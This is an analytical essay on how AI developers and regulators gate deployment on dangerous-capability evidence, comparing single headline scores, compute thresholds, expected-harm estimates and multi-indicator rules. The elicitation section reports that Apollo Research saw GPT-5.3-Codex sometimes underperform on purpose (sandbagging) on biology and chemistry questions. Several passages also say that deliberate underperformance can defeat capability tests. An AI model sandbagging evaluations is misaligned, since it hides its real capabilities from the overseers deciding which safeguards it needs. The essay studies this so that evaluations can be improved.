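# One Dangerous-Capability Score or Several Indicators as the Gate for AI Deployment

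## What a capability gate is and what its scores measure

A capability gate is a rule under which an AI model's release, or its release without extra safeguards, depends on evidence about what the model can do. Developers of the most advanced models apply such rules to a few severe dangers, mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Before release, they test the model, compare the results with thresholds they set in advance, and decide which protections it needs. Nobody can observe a dangerous capability directly, and the test scores are noisy and vary with how hard testers try to get the model's best performance. People in the field disagree about how much these decisions should depend on any one score.

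METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, twelve had published one, and nine of those policies contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds, and signatories of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act commit to measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities. The methods are less settled: *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found no stable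 scientific consensus, and safety practices that often fit poorly with established risk management.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

A gate starts with a threat scenario. Experts describe how an attacker might cause severe harm and identify the steps at which most people who tried it today would fail. From this scenario, the developer writes a capability threshold, the level of capability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Policies usually state this level in words, so the developer picks or builds tests to approximate it. The developer also sets a trigger score for each test, the result that counts as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. After the model is tested, someone decides how to act on the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, an internal group of leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which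 company leadership can accept or reject.

A company could draw its line somewhere else along this chain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, covers four kinds of threshold. A risk threshold caps the estimated likelihood and size of the harm itself, much as aviation regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most direct approach, but advanced AI lacks aviation's long records and well-understood ways of failing. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. With an outcome threshold, the developer names unacceptable results and asks whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one.

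Most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than computing power is and are easier to measure than risk. But a capability threshold can fail to account for how people will use the system after release, and the Forum left open how to determine whether a model has crossed one.

### One sentence and three tests

OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber capability leaves much for the tests to settle, because it is a single sentence with no number. A model reaches it by removing whatever now limits the scale of cyber operations, for instance by carrying out a whole attack by itself on "reasonably hardened targets", or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" security flaws without human work. An expert would have to decide what counts as reasonably hardened or operationally relevant.

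OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model released that February, describes how the company turned this sentence into scores. Its staff reviewed past cyber incidents that had done severe harm by either route. They found that each incident had required skill at finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish towards a goal, and doing so consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI then matched a test to each skill.

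| Test | Skill it stands for | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, professional level | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | At least one success in twelve attempts at a challenge | Designing and running a whole campaign |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Success on a single attempt, averaged over three runs | Everything except web applications |
| Cyber Range | End-to-end operations | At least one success in sixteen attempts at a scenario | The defences of a hardened target and the clutter of a real network |

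The percentages therefore mean different things, even when the tests bear on the same sentence about automated cyber operations. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80% on Cyber Range, a set of fifteen attack scenarios in an emulated network, because it completed twelve of them at least once in sixteen tries. The score does not mean that it has a four-in-five chance of breaking in on a given attempt. Its 90% on CVE-Bench, where it had to find and exploit flaws in real web applications without seeing their source code, is a single-attempt success rate on the 34 challenges (of 40) that OpenAI ran. On CyScenarioBench, where the security lab Irregular set it multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, it solved none.

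OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High anyway because it had passed the trigger scores on all three of the company's own tests. OpenAI calls passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for High, but it meant that the company could no longer rule the capability out. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had scored 87% on CVE-Bench and 53% on Cyber Range, and OpenAI had judged that it lacked the operational consistency High requires. The wording of the threshold doesn't specify where the line should fall between the two models' scores, so the trigger scores are a separate judgement, and OpenAI could have set them higher or lower under the same wording.

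Other companies have tried to narrow the gap between the threshold in a policy and the score on a test. Among the policies METR compared, the one from Magic, a developer of coding models, puts numbers in the threshold. A model meets it if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities tenfold, or if there is a substantial chance that someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing could use it to break critical infrastructure. No benchmark measures these quantities. xAI instead wrote a test result into its policy. To pass its criterion for chemical and biological misuse, a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. The threshold is therefore a test score, but that score measures how often a model refuses, and a model that refuses may still have the knowledge.

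### What a score is evidence of

A developer wants to know a model's latent capability, meaning what it could do at its best, such as whether GPT-5.3-Codex, with a skilled operator and good tools, could take over a well-defended company network. Testers estimate this from indicators, which are any measurements they read as signs of latent capability, such as the 80% on Cyber Range or an expert's findings after a week of trying to misuse the model. How close an indicator comes to latent capability depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. For the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), for example, the company let the model spread its work over up to ten context windows (the stretches of text a model can take in at once) because the output of a long attack soon fills one.

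A capability gate can miss a danger by rating a model below the threshold when it is really above it, so that a system that could automate attacks on hardened networks is released with ordinary safeguards. It can also raise a false alarm and put a model that can only solve practice puzzles behind identity checks and heavy monitoring. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers may deliberately send too many models on for deeper testing, because overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running another test.

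Much of this testing consists of rule-out tests, in which developers take a low score as evidence that the model lacks the capability. The Forum describes several ways to build one. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe without safeguards. If the new model consistently scores lower, it should be safe too. Another is to look for a bottleneck. If experts are right that novices cannot make a biological weapon without laboratory skill, and the model cannot supply that skill, then novices still cannot make the weapon. The most demanding is to simulate a large part of the attack and compare how often people succeed with and without the model's help. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could not rule out High capability in cyber, but it did rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, based on two tests where the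 model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly worse.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, and a simple equation shows why:

score = latent capability − elicitation shortfall + random error

The elicitation shortfall is the amount by which the score understates what the model can do when testers elicit it fully, so it is never negative. Apart from random error, the score is therefore a lower bound on the model's latent capability. A low score does not rule out high capability, because the shortfall may be large. In its framework, OpenAI likewise regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

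The shortfall has several known causes, and OpenAI's two system cards contain examples of most of them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in a set on biological threats, so its score did not measure what it knew. GPT-5.2-thinking appeared to get worse at laboratory troubleshooting because it declined, or only partly answered, 30% of the questions. OpenAI counts such refusals as correct answers when it checks whether a model has crossed a threshold. Models can also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw GPT-5.3-Codex do this at times on biology and chemistry questions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved none of the six hard challenges in Irregular's tests, but Irregular did not have time to experiment much with the feature that lets the model work across several context windows, so the result does not show whether the model could have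 solved any with fuller use of that feature.

Even if a test draws out everything a model can do, a low score can mislead if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck to test. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that an attacker might combine two models that each score low alone, or wait for better tools.

High scores can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from twenty vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra still far outperformed the previous model. New questions can greatly reduce doubts about contamination, but no amount of further prompting can prove that testers have found the best prompt.

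### What the decision is about

At a capability gate, a developer usually decides which safeguards a model needs, rather than simply whether to release it. In OpenAI's framework, a High model must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the level above, "Critical", must also have them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September the company concluded from benchmarks and expert assessments together that it was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra broadly two days later with stronger protections, having planned to open the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built specifically to find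 and exploit security flaws, also has a Critical rating, and NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* describes its release to vetted customers.

Developers sometimes withhold a model entirely. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include conditions for halting deployment. These policies can also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting its framework.

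### Several dangers and several indicators

The number of dangers a developer tracks is separate from the number of indicators it uses for each. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common dangers in the policies that METR compared, and some companies add persuasion, self-replication or deception of the developer. Hardly anyone thinks that a model's weakness in biology should offset its strength in cyber. OpenAI accordingly judged GPT-5.3-Codex separately in three areas, treating it as High in biology and cyber but not in AI self-improvement.

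The dispute is over what should decide a single verdict, such as the one on cyber. One view is that the verdict should rest on a headline measure, which is a single number from one test or from an index that combines many. A second view is that it should rest on several indicators and a rule fixed in advance, such as making safeguards mandatory as soon as any one indicator passes its trigger score. A third view is that people should judge all the evidence together, with test scores as one input.

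Supporters of these views disagree about whether adding indicators reduces random error, how much elicitation changes the scores, whether the tests measure one underlying capability or several, and how to make a decision when the truth about a model remains unknown.

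## The case for one headline measure

Supporters of a headline measure want a gate that produces the same result whoever applies it. Under OpenAI's threshold for High cyber capability, the result depends on the judgement of experts and company leaders. If the rule required stronger safeguards once a model completed a particular test under set conditions, an outside auditor could run the test and check the company's conclusion. A legislature could write the rule into law, and a regulator could penalise a company for breaking it.

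Fixing the number in advance also leaves a company less room to rationalize a release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate. The Frontier Model Forum expects decisions to become more ad hoc without thresholds set beforehand. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), competition also pushes companies to match a rival that adopts a weaker or vaguer trigger.

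Two releases in April 2026 illustrate the case for a shared measure. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on TLO, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model High and introduced safeguards, including an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts (an earlier evaluation had found three). Anthropic could still take precautions, but its policy had no cyber threshold, so the result did not require any. If both companies had agreed to require stronger safeguards after any complete attack, both models would have triggered them.

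The headline measure can be the result of a single test, a composite index in which a high score on one test can offset a low score on another, or an estimate of expected harm, such as dollars of damage per year. A single test is the easiest to repeat but covers the least. An index covers more, but it is harder to say what a given score means for an attacker. Expected harm is closest to what the public cares about, but nobody can measure it directly.

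### Training compute, the number already in law

Lawmakers have so far relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than on a test result. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

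The Commission can also designate a model below the EU's numerical threshold if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. According to RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, these include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The law therefore combines an automatic threshold with a judgement based on several indicators, which can catch models that the threshold misses.

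Compute works well as an automatic trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider could check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall on the companies with the most resources. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives these reasons and recommends using compute to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a separate paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve a closer look.

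These defenders do not use compute to judge whether a model is dangerous, and Koessler and colleagues explicitly reject it as a condition for letting a risky release go ahead. One reason is that a gate for cyberattacks concerns an individual skill, and Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on individual ones. Compute also leaves out how a company distributes a model and how people use it, which is one reason *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends it, if at all, as an easy first filter. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no legal regime that imposes duties based on this kind of computing.

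A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Erben and colleagues would raise it to 10²⁶, because the present threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But a regulator whose aim is to catch every model above a given capability would instead have to lower the threshold over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

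*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) avoids this choice by defining a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best system on a broad set of benchmarks. This relative threshold adjusts automatically as the best systems improve, but applying it requires benchmarks that auditors can trust.

External verification, one of the main attractions of compute as a measure, is still mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it compared rely on companies' self-reported figures.

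### Expected harm as a common scale

UK nuclear regulators, like those in aviation, limit the risk itself. They treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A similar rule for AI might forbid any release that raises the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a few percentage points. Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in measuring different dangers in the same units, because a company could then avoid spending heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one.

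Koessler and colleagues (2024) do not want risk estimates to decide releases yet, because the estimates are too unreliable. They propose that a company state how much risk it accepts, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk exceeds its limit. That level would inform the capability threshold, along with other considerations, and the company would then rely mainly on capability tests. This would at least make companies consider probability. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. A threshold set without considering likelihood may be too strict if, for example, attackers cannot access the model.

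Anterola and colleagues tried to turn this approach into numbers. They want companies to share a minimum threshold and a procedure for measuring it, while leaving each company free to be stricter. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from the harm expected in a year from each type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm added by AI is the difference between this figure with and without the model, summed over all types of attack. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, the estimate assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It assumes that a model like Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts, 60% of which succeed, adding $12 billion. The 60% is based on Mythos Preview completing the attack in six of ten attempts on TLO.

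Across ten types of attack, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is available to the public. Anterola and colleagues then adjust this figure for how much access each kind of release gives attackers. The range in the table reflects uncertainty about the total cost of cybercrime.

| Kind of release | Added harm per year, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can copy and modify the model) | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
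| Public access through the developer | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The paper uses the $1 billion of damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk as a reference point. To keep damage below that amount, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them.

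Anterola and colleagues are right to call these figures illustrative. They begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to that total. The adjustments for each kind of release are their own assumptions. When they calculated the success rate for taking over a corporate network by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of the attack, they got 8.4% instead of 60%. The $1 billion in California's law also refers to a single incident, while most of their total comes from many small crimes over a year.

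A more basic problem for a gate is that the total hardly depends on the dangerous capability. Almost $50 billion of it comes from phishing, fraud and other common attacks, and the calculation keeps that part fixed when it compares models. For a model that never completes the attack on TLO, the total is still $49.9 billion, about fifty times the reference point, so public release would fail this test whether or not the model could take over a company network.

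Anterola and colleagues base their minimum threshold for cyber on a single test. A model needs stronger safeguards once it completes the whole TLO attack with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), with the test software and number of attempts fixed in advance. No model had done this before 2026. They set the threshold at any success rate above zero because a figure such as 5% would be harder to defend. To stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose is above zero after a single success, so this requirement doesn't solve the problem.

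This minimum is also less demanding than OpenAI's current practice. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in February, completed none of its ten attempts on TLO, so the shared rule would have required no extra safeguards. No one could enforce the rule today either, since SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework and no regulator has the power to hold companies to a common one. Anterola and colleagues describe their threshold as a minimum for setting and auditing company thresholds, and leave release decisions to a fuller review.

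### Why there is no number for biology

The same equation gives no usable figure for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can check their estimates against real incidents. Experts can also estimate how many people would attempt a sophisticated biological attack, how often they would succeed and how many people they would kill, but such attacks are too rare to provide a record for testing those estimates.

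Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the probabilities of getting through each. Models already score near the top on written questions about planning, but several other stages depend on materials and practical skill. Suppose an attacker gets through planning half the time and through all the other stages once in a hundred attempts. Perfect planning would raise the overall chance of success from 0.5% to 1%. That would trigger a rule requiring safeguards whenever a model doubles the chance of success, even though the attack would still fail 99% of the time.

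The minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues sketch therefore counts only improvements at the physical and practical stages. A model would cross it if its help at those stages raised the chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, even after allowing for uncertainty. Nobody has yet produced the estimates this would need. They also warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are lowering the practical barriers, so the chances of success at these stages may not stay low.

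Anthropic's uplift trial, which compares how well people do with and without a model's help, is the closest thing to a single measure of the whole process. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the line of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A gate that relied on this number alone would have put Opus 4.5 below the line, but Anthropic kept it in the same category as Opus 4, which it had treated as past its lower biological threshold as a precaution.

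### Measuring the pace of AI research

Automated AI research has no precedent from which to estimate harm, so Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold compatible with the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's policy refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to double the normal pace over a year, where automation is a plausible cause. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating" and gives no number.

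Both numerical thresholds amount to a gain of twelve months of progress over the normal pace. Three months at five times that pace produce fifteen months of progress, and a year at double the pace produces twenty-four. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of at least five times the trend over at least three months.

The pace is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored about 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored about 145. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 between two earlier Claude models. The ratio is about 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

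Anyone with the scores and release dates can repeat this calculation, which is much of what supporters of a headline measure want. However, the calculation detects acceleration only after it has happened, and a company could lower its measured pace by delaying a release. The calculation also cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company used more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that much faster progress may call for extra precautions whatever its cause, because it would make other dangers grow faster too.

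### When the number becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The worry with ordinary benchmarks is that developers will push scores up, but a capability gate gives them a reason to keep scores down, because a low score can spare them the cost of safeguards.

Developers can already do this with compute thresholds in several ways. *Beyond Training* cites four techniques a developer could use to build a highly capable model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computing power when the model runs. Erben and colleagues expect any legal definition of compute to encourage designs that comply on paper but defeat its purpose. Estimates of harm have a similar weakness, because a company can still dispute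 how much risk there is after the acceptable level has been fixed. Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit on risk gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

Vague thresholds are at least as easy to manipulate as a single score, and a shared test procedure removes some of the opportunities. If an independent institute runs the test with fixed software and a fixed budget, the developer cannot get a low score by testing half-heartedly. But this does not help much if the model refuses to answer or underperforms on purpose. A developer can also score low on a dangerous-capability test and still have a product that sells, whereas training less to stay below a compute threshold usually makes the product worse.

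A test can stop being useful as models improve, even if nobody games it. Anterola and colleagues ruled out Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because models already score about 93%, and they ruled out OpenAI's long-form questions on biological threats for the same reason. Their own cyber threshold cannot show whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview needs stricter safeguards, because both models have passed it.

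They therefore propose further thresholds above it, including one for finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities. They suggest using CyberGym for this, a set of 1,507 tasks on which the best published score was about 20%. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of CyberGym under OpenAI's own test conditions. Part of the difference may be progress, since the 20% comes from a 2025 study, but the two scores are not comparable. A legal threshold would have to specify the tasks and conditions as well as the test.

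### Whether a composite index solves these problems

An index with replaceable parts seems to answer both objections. Its maintainers can add a harder benchmark when models master one, and a developer who wants to change the total has to change many scores. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed such an index for the EU's AI Act in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Their index combines benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU-Pro for knowledge and HumanEval for programming, with weights from a statistical analysis. They recommend updating it every six months and guarding against deliberate underperformance.

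The index's threshold depends on the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. This makes benchmarks easier to replace, because testers can run the reference model on new ones and adjust the threshold to match. The index can therefore outlast any single benchmark, as long as someone keeps producing harder tests.

Updating a headline measure with new benchmarks removes some of the certainty that made it attractive, because someone has to choose them and that choice can affect which models cross the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that a group of experts oversee the choice, which brings judgement back into the process. Different versions of an index can also diverge. Anthropic calculates its version of Epoch's index from a different selection of benchmarks and says that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Using more tests also doesn't stop a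 developer from holding back on all of them.

These problems matter less for the threshold on AI research, which depends on how fast the score rises. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the rate of increase changes little with the choice of benchmarks. A gate for cyberattacks depends on the level of one skill, which an index can hide. Suppose an index averages four tests and a score of 60 triggers extra safeguards. A model that scores 90 on hacking and 40 on each of the others averages 52.5, so it would not trigger them. Replacing the other three tests with harder ones would lower its average further.

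## The case for several indicators under a fixed rule

An index can hide a single dangerous skill, so some people would keep the scores separate. A developer would run several tests for the same danger and decide in advance which combinations of results require stronger safeguards.

Every test has blind spots, so a developer that uses both CVE-Bench and Cyber Range has a better chance of noticing a dangerous skill than one that relies on only one of them. Serious attacks also draw on several skills, and a model may be strong in just one. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), which covers a policy from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, points out that a model can trail the leaders on broad evaluations and still have a worrying ability in one specific task.

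A rule fixed in advance also keeps much of the appeal of a single score. If safeguards are mandatory whenever any of three scores reaches 60, an auditor who has the scores can check the decision quickly. Unless the rule averages the scores, nobody has to work out how many points of stealth equal one point of hacking skill.

### Five rules and the models they stop

Suppose a developer uses three tests of cyber capability. An exploits test measures how well a model finds and uses software flaws, a takeover test measures whether it can seize a simulated company network, and a stealth test measures whether it can avoid detection while doing so. The exploits test is cheap and automated, while the other two cost far more to run. Each test gives a score from 0 to 100, with a trigger score of 60.

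The table applies five rules to five invented models. "Stop" means that the developer must add safeguards before release.

| Model | Exploits, takeover, stealth | Any-crossing | All-crossing | Two of three | Equal-weight average | Cheap screen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 45, 45 | Stop | Release | Release | Stop (61.7) | Release |
| B | 40, 65, 65 | Stop | Release | Stop | Release (56.7) | Release |
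| C | 65, 65, 65 | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop (65.0) | Stop |
| D | 55, 70, 40 | Stop | Release | Release | Release (55.0) | Stop |
| E | 55, 55, 55 | Release | Release | Release | Release (55.0) | Release |

Under the any-crossing rule, one score at or above the trigger is enough to require extra safeguards, so only model E can be released without them. A company may word the same rule as "release only if all scores are below the trigger", which is easy to confuse with the all-crossing rule because of the word "all". The all-crossing rule requires extra safeguards only if every score reaches the trigger, so a single score below it is enough to release a model without them. Four of the five models would be released this way, including model A, which scored 95 on exploits.

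Requiring two crossings out of three is a compromise: a single anomalous result can't stop a model, but a model that is weak in only one skill can still be stopped. However, the rule ignores how far a score is above the trigger, so it treats model A's 95 the same as a 60.

An average does take the size of each score into account. Model A's 95 raises its average enough for the rule to stop it, despite its two scores of 45. Model B crosses two triggers, but its 40 on exploits lowers its average enough for the rule to allow its release. The result also depends on the weights. If the developer counts the takeover test twice, model A's average falls from 61.7 to 57.5 and the model no longer needs safeguards.

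The last rule saves money. The developer gives every model the exploits test, with a lower trigger of 50, and runs the expensive tests only on models that reach it. A score of 60 on either expensive test then requires safeguards. OpenAI also tests in two stages. In this example, model A reaches the trigger and the expensive tests clear it, but model B scores below the trigger and is released without anyone learning that it can take over a network undetected. A screen is safe only if a model that scores below its trigger could not be dangerous in some other way.

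How often each rule misclassifies a model depends on the random error in the scores and on whether errors are correlated across tests. But even with perfect scores, the five rules would give different results because they rest on different assumptions about how skills combine to cause harm.

### When a high score may offset a low one

People who build country rankings have long faced this problem. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, calls the offsetting of low scores by high ones compensability. Suppose one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures and another scores 6 on each. Both average 6, although life in them would be very different. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the first country only 2.1 and the second 6.

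The geometric mean would be a poor remedy in a capability gate. It lowers the overall score when results are uneven, which is sensible when a low score means bad schools or dirty air, but makes an uneven model look safer when a high score means danger. Model A's geometric mean is 57.7, so using it would release a model that the ordinary average would block.

In a 2009 paper on ranking countries, Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo criticise how people choose weights. Designers usually give a measure a large weight because they think it is important, but in an average, the weights determine how much of one score offsets another. If exploits count for 50% and stealth for 25%, a gain of one point on exploits cancels a loss of two points on stealth, however skilled the model is at either. Few security specialists would accept that trade-off if asked directly. Munda and Nardo argue that designers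 who want weights to express importance need a method that does not let scores offset each other, such as voting among the measures. The two-of-three rule is a simple version of this.

Some indices rule out offsetting for only one pair of measures. Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, estimates countries' productive capacity by multiplying a score for AI infrastructure and innovation by a score for regulation and ethics. If either score is zero, the country gets no credit for the other. Shin did not find statistical support for this interaction in data from 144 countries and presents it as a planning rule. A gate that multiplies scores would need a stronger basis, namely evidence that the harm requires both skills.

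To decide how far scores should offset each other, a developer therefore has to know how the harm comes about. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success at each of two tasks and a 5% chance at a third. If an attack needs all three, and success at one doesn't affect the others, its chance of success is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 4%

The weak step protects almost completely, and an all-crossing rule makes sense. If the three tasks are separate ways to do the same damage, the attack fails only when all of them fail:

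1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 99%

The weakness then gives no protection, and the only rule that fits is one that triggers when any indicator crosses its threshold. The average of the three chances, 62%, is wrong in both cases. An average is more appropriate when the tests are several noisy measurements of one skill, or when each skill adds its own share to the total harm, as with losses from different kinds of fraud.

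OpenAI uses an all-crossing rule at least for ruling models out, since a model must pass all three of its cyber tests before it can count as High. The requirement fits past incidents, but human attackers carried those out, and an attack that needs three skills may not need all three from the model. A criminal group with experienced operators may only lack someone who can find new flaws, and Model A would supply that skill. An all-crossing rule is therefore safe only if the developer can show that attackers could not get any skill the model lacks from their own staff, another model or ordinary software.

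### Endpoints in drug trials

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar choice for decades, because a trial usually measures a drug's effect in several ways, called endpoints. Suppose a useless drug is tested on two unrelated endpoints, with a 5% chance of a false success on each. If success on either were enough, it would have nearly a 10% chance of appearing to work. With ten endpoints, the chance would be about 40%. In its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration therefore expects companies to control the overall chance of a false success, for instance by dividing the 5% among the endpoints.

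For some diseases, a drug has to succeed on every one of its main endpoints, which are then called co-primary. In Alzheimer's disease, for example, regulators have looked for improvement in both thinking and daily functioning, since a small gain on a memory test may make no difference to a patient's life. Adding endpoints that a drug must also meet gives a useless drug no extra chances to pass, so the company does not have to divide the 5% among them. But it makes a useful drug more likely to fail. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two endpoints, and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. A company could partly offset this by accepting weaker evidence on each endpoint, but the guidance generally rules this out.

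Under the any-crossing rule, a model must stay below the trigger on every test before the developer can release it without extra safeguards. Drug trials with co-primary endpoints work the same way, because the drug must succeed on every endpoint. Each extra test makes a missed danger less likely but a false alarm more likely.

The stricter standard used for drug trials in which one success is enough would do harm here. A developer might argue that it should raise every trigger score whenever it adds a test, to keep the number of false alarms constant. In drug trials, the stricter standard protects patients from useless drugs, but higher trigger scores would spare the developer some false alarms by letting a larger number of dangerous models through.

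### "One out, all out" in European rivers

The EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000 contains an any-crossing rule. Scientists assess the ecological status of a river or lake from several groups of organisms, including fish, invertebrates and plants, and from supporting evidence such as nutrient levels. They place each in one of five classes, from high to bad, and the river or lake as a whole can be classed no higher than its worst group of organisms. Regulators call this "one out, all out". Its defenders argue that a river with dying fish is unhealthy even if its plants are thriving.

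The main complaint is that adding indicators can lower a river's class but never raise it. Suppose each indicator has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a healthy river, and the errors are independent. With four indicators, 34% of healthy rivers would fail, and with eight, 57%. A government that monitors more carefully may therefore report worse rivers than a neighbour that monitors less. A river can also improve on three of four indicators and stay in the same class, so the rule can hide progress.

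A single indicator can decide nearly every result. The directive rates chemical pollution separately, and a water body fails if any one listed substance exceeds its limit. In 2018 the European Environment Agency reported that 38% of surface waters had good chemical status. Only 3% would have failed leaving out mercury and other pollutants that persist almost everywhere. The EU had by then allowed governments to map those pollutants separately, so that the public could see the results for the others.

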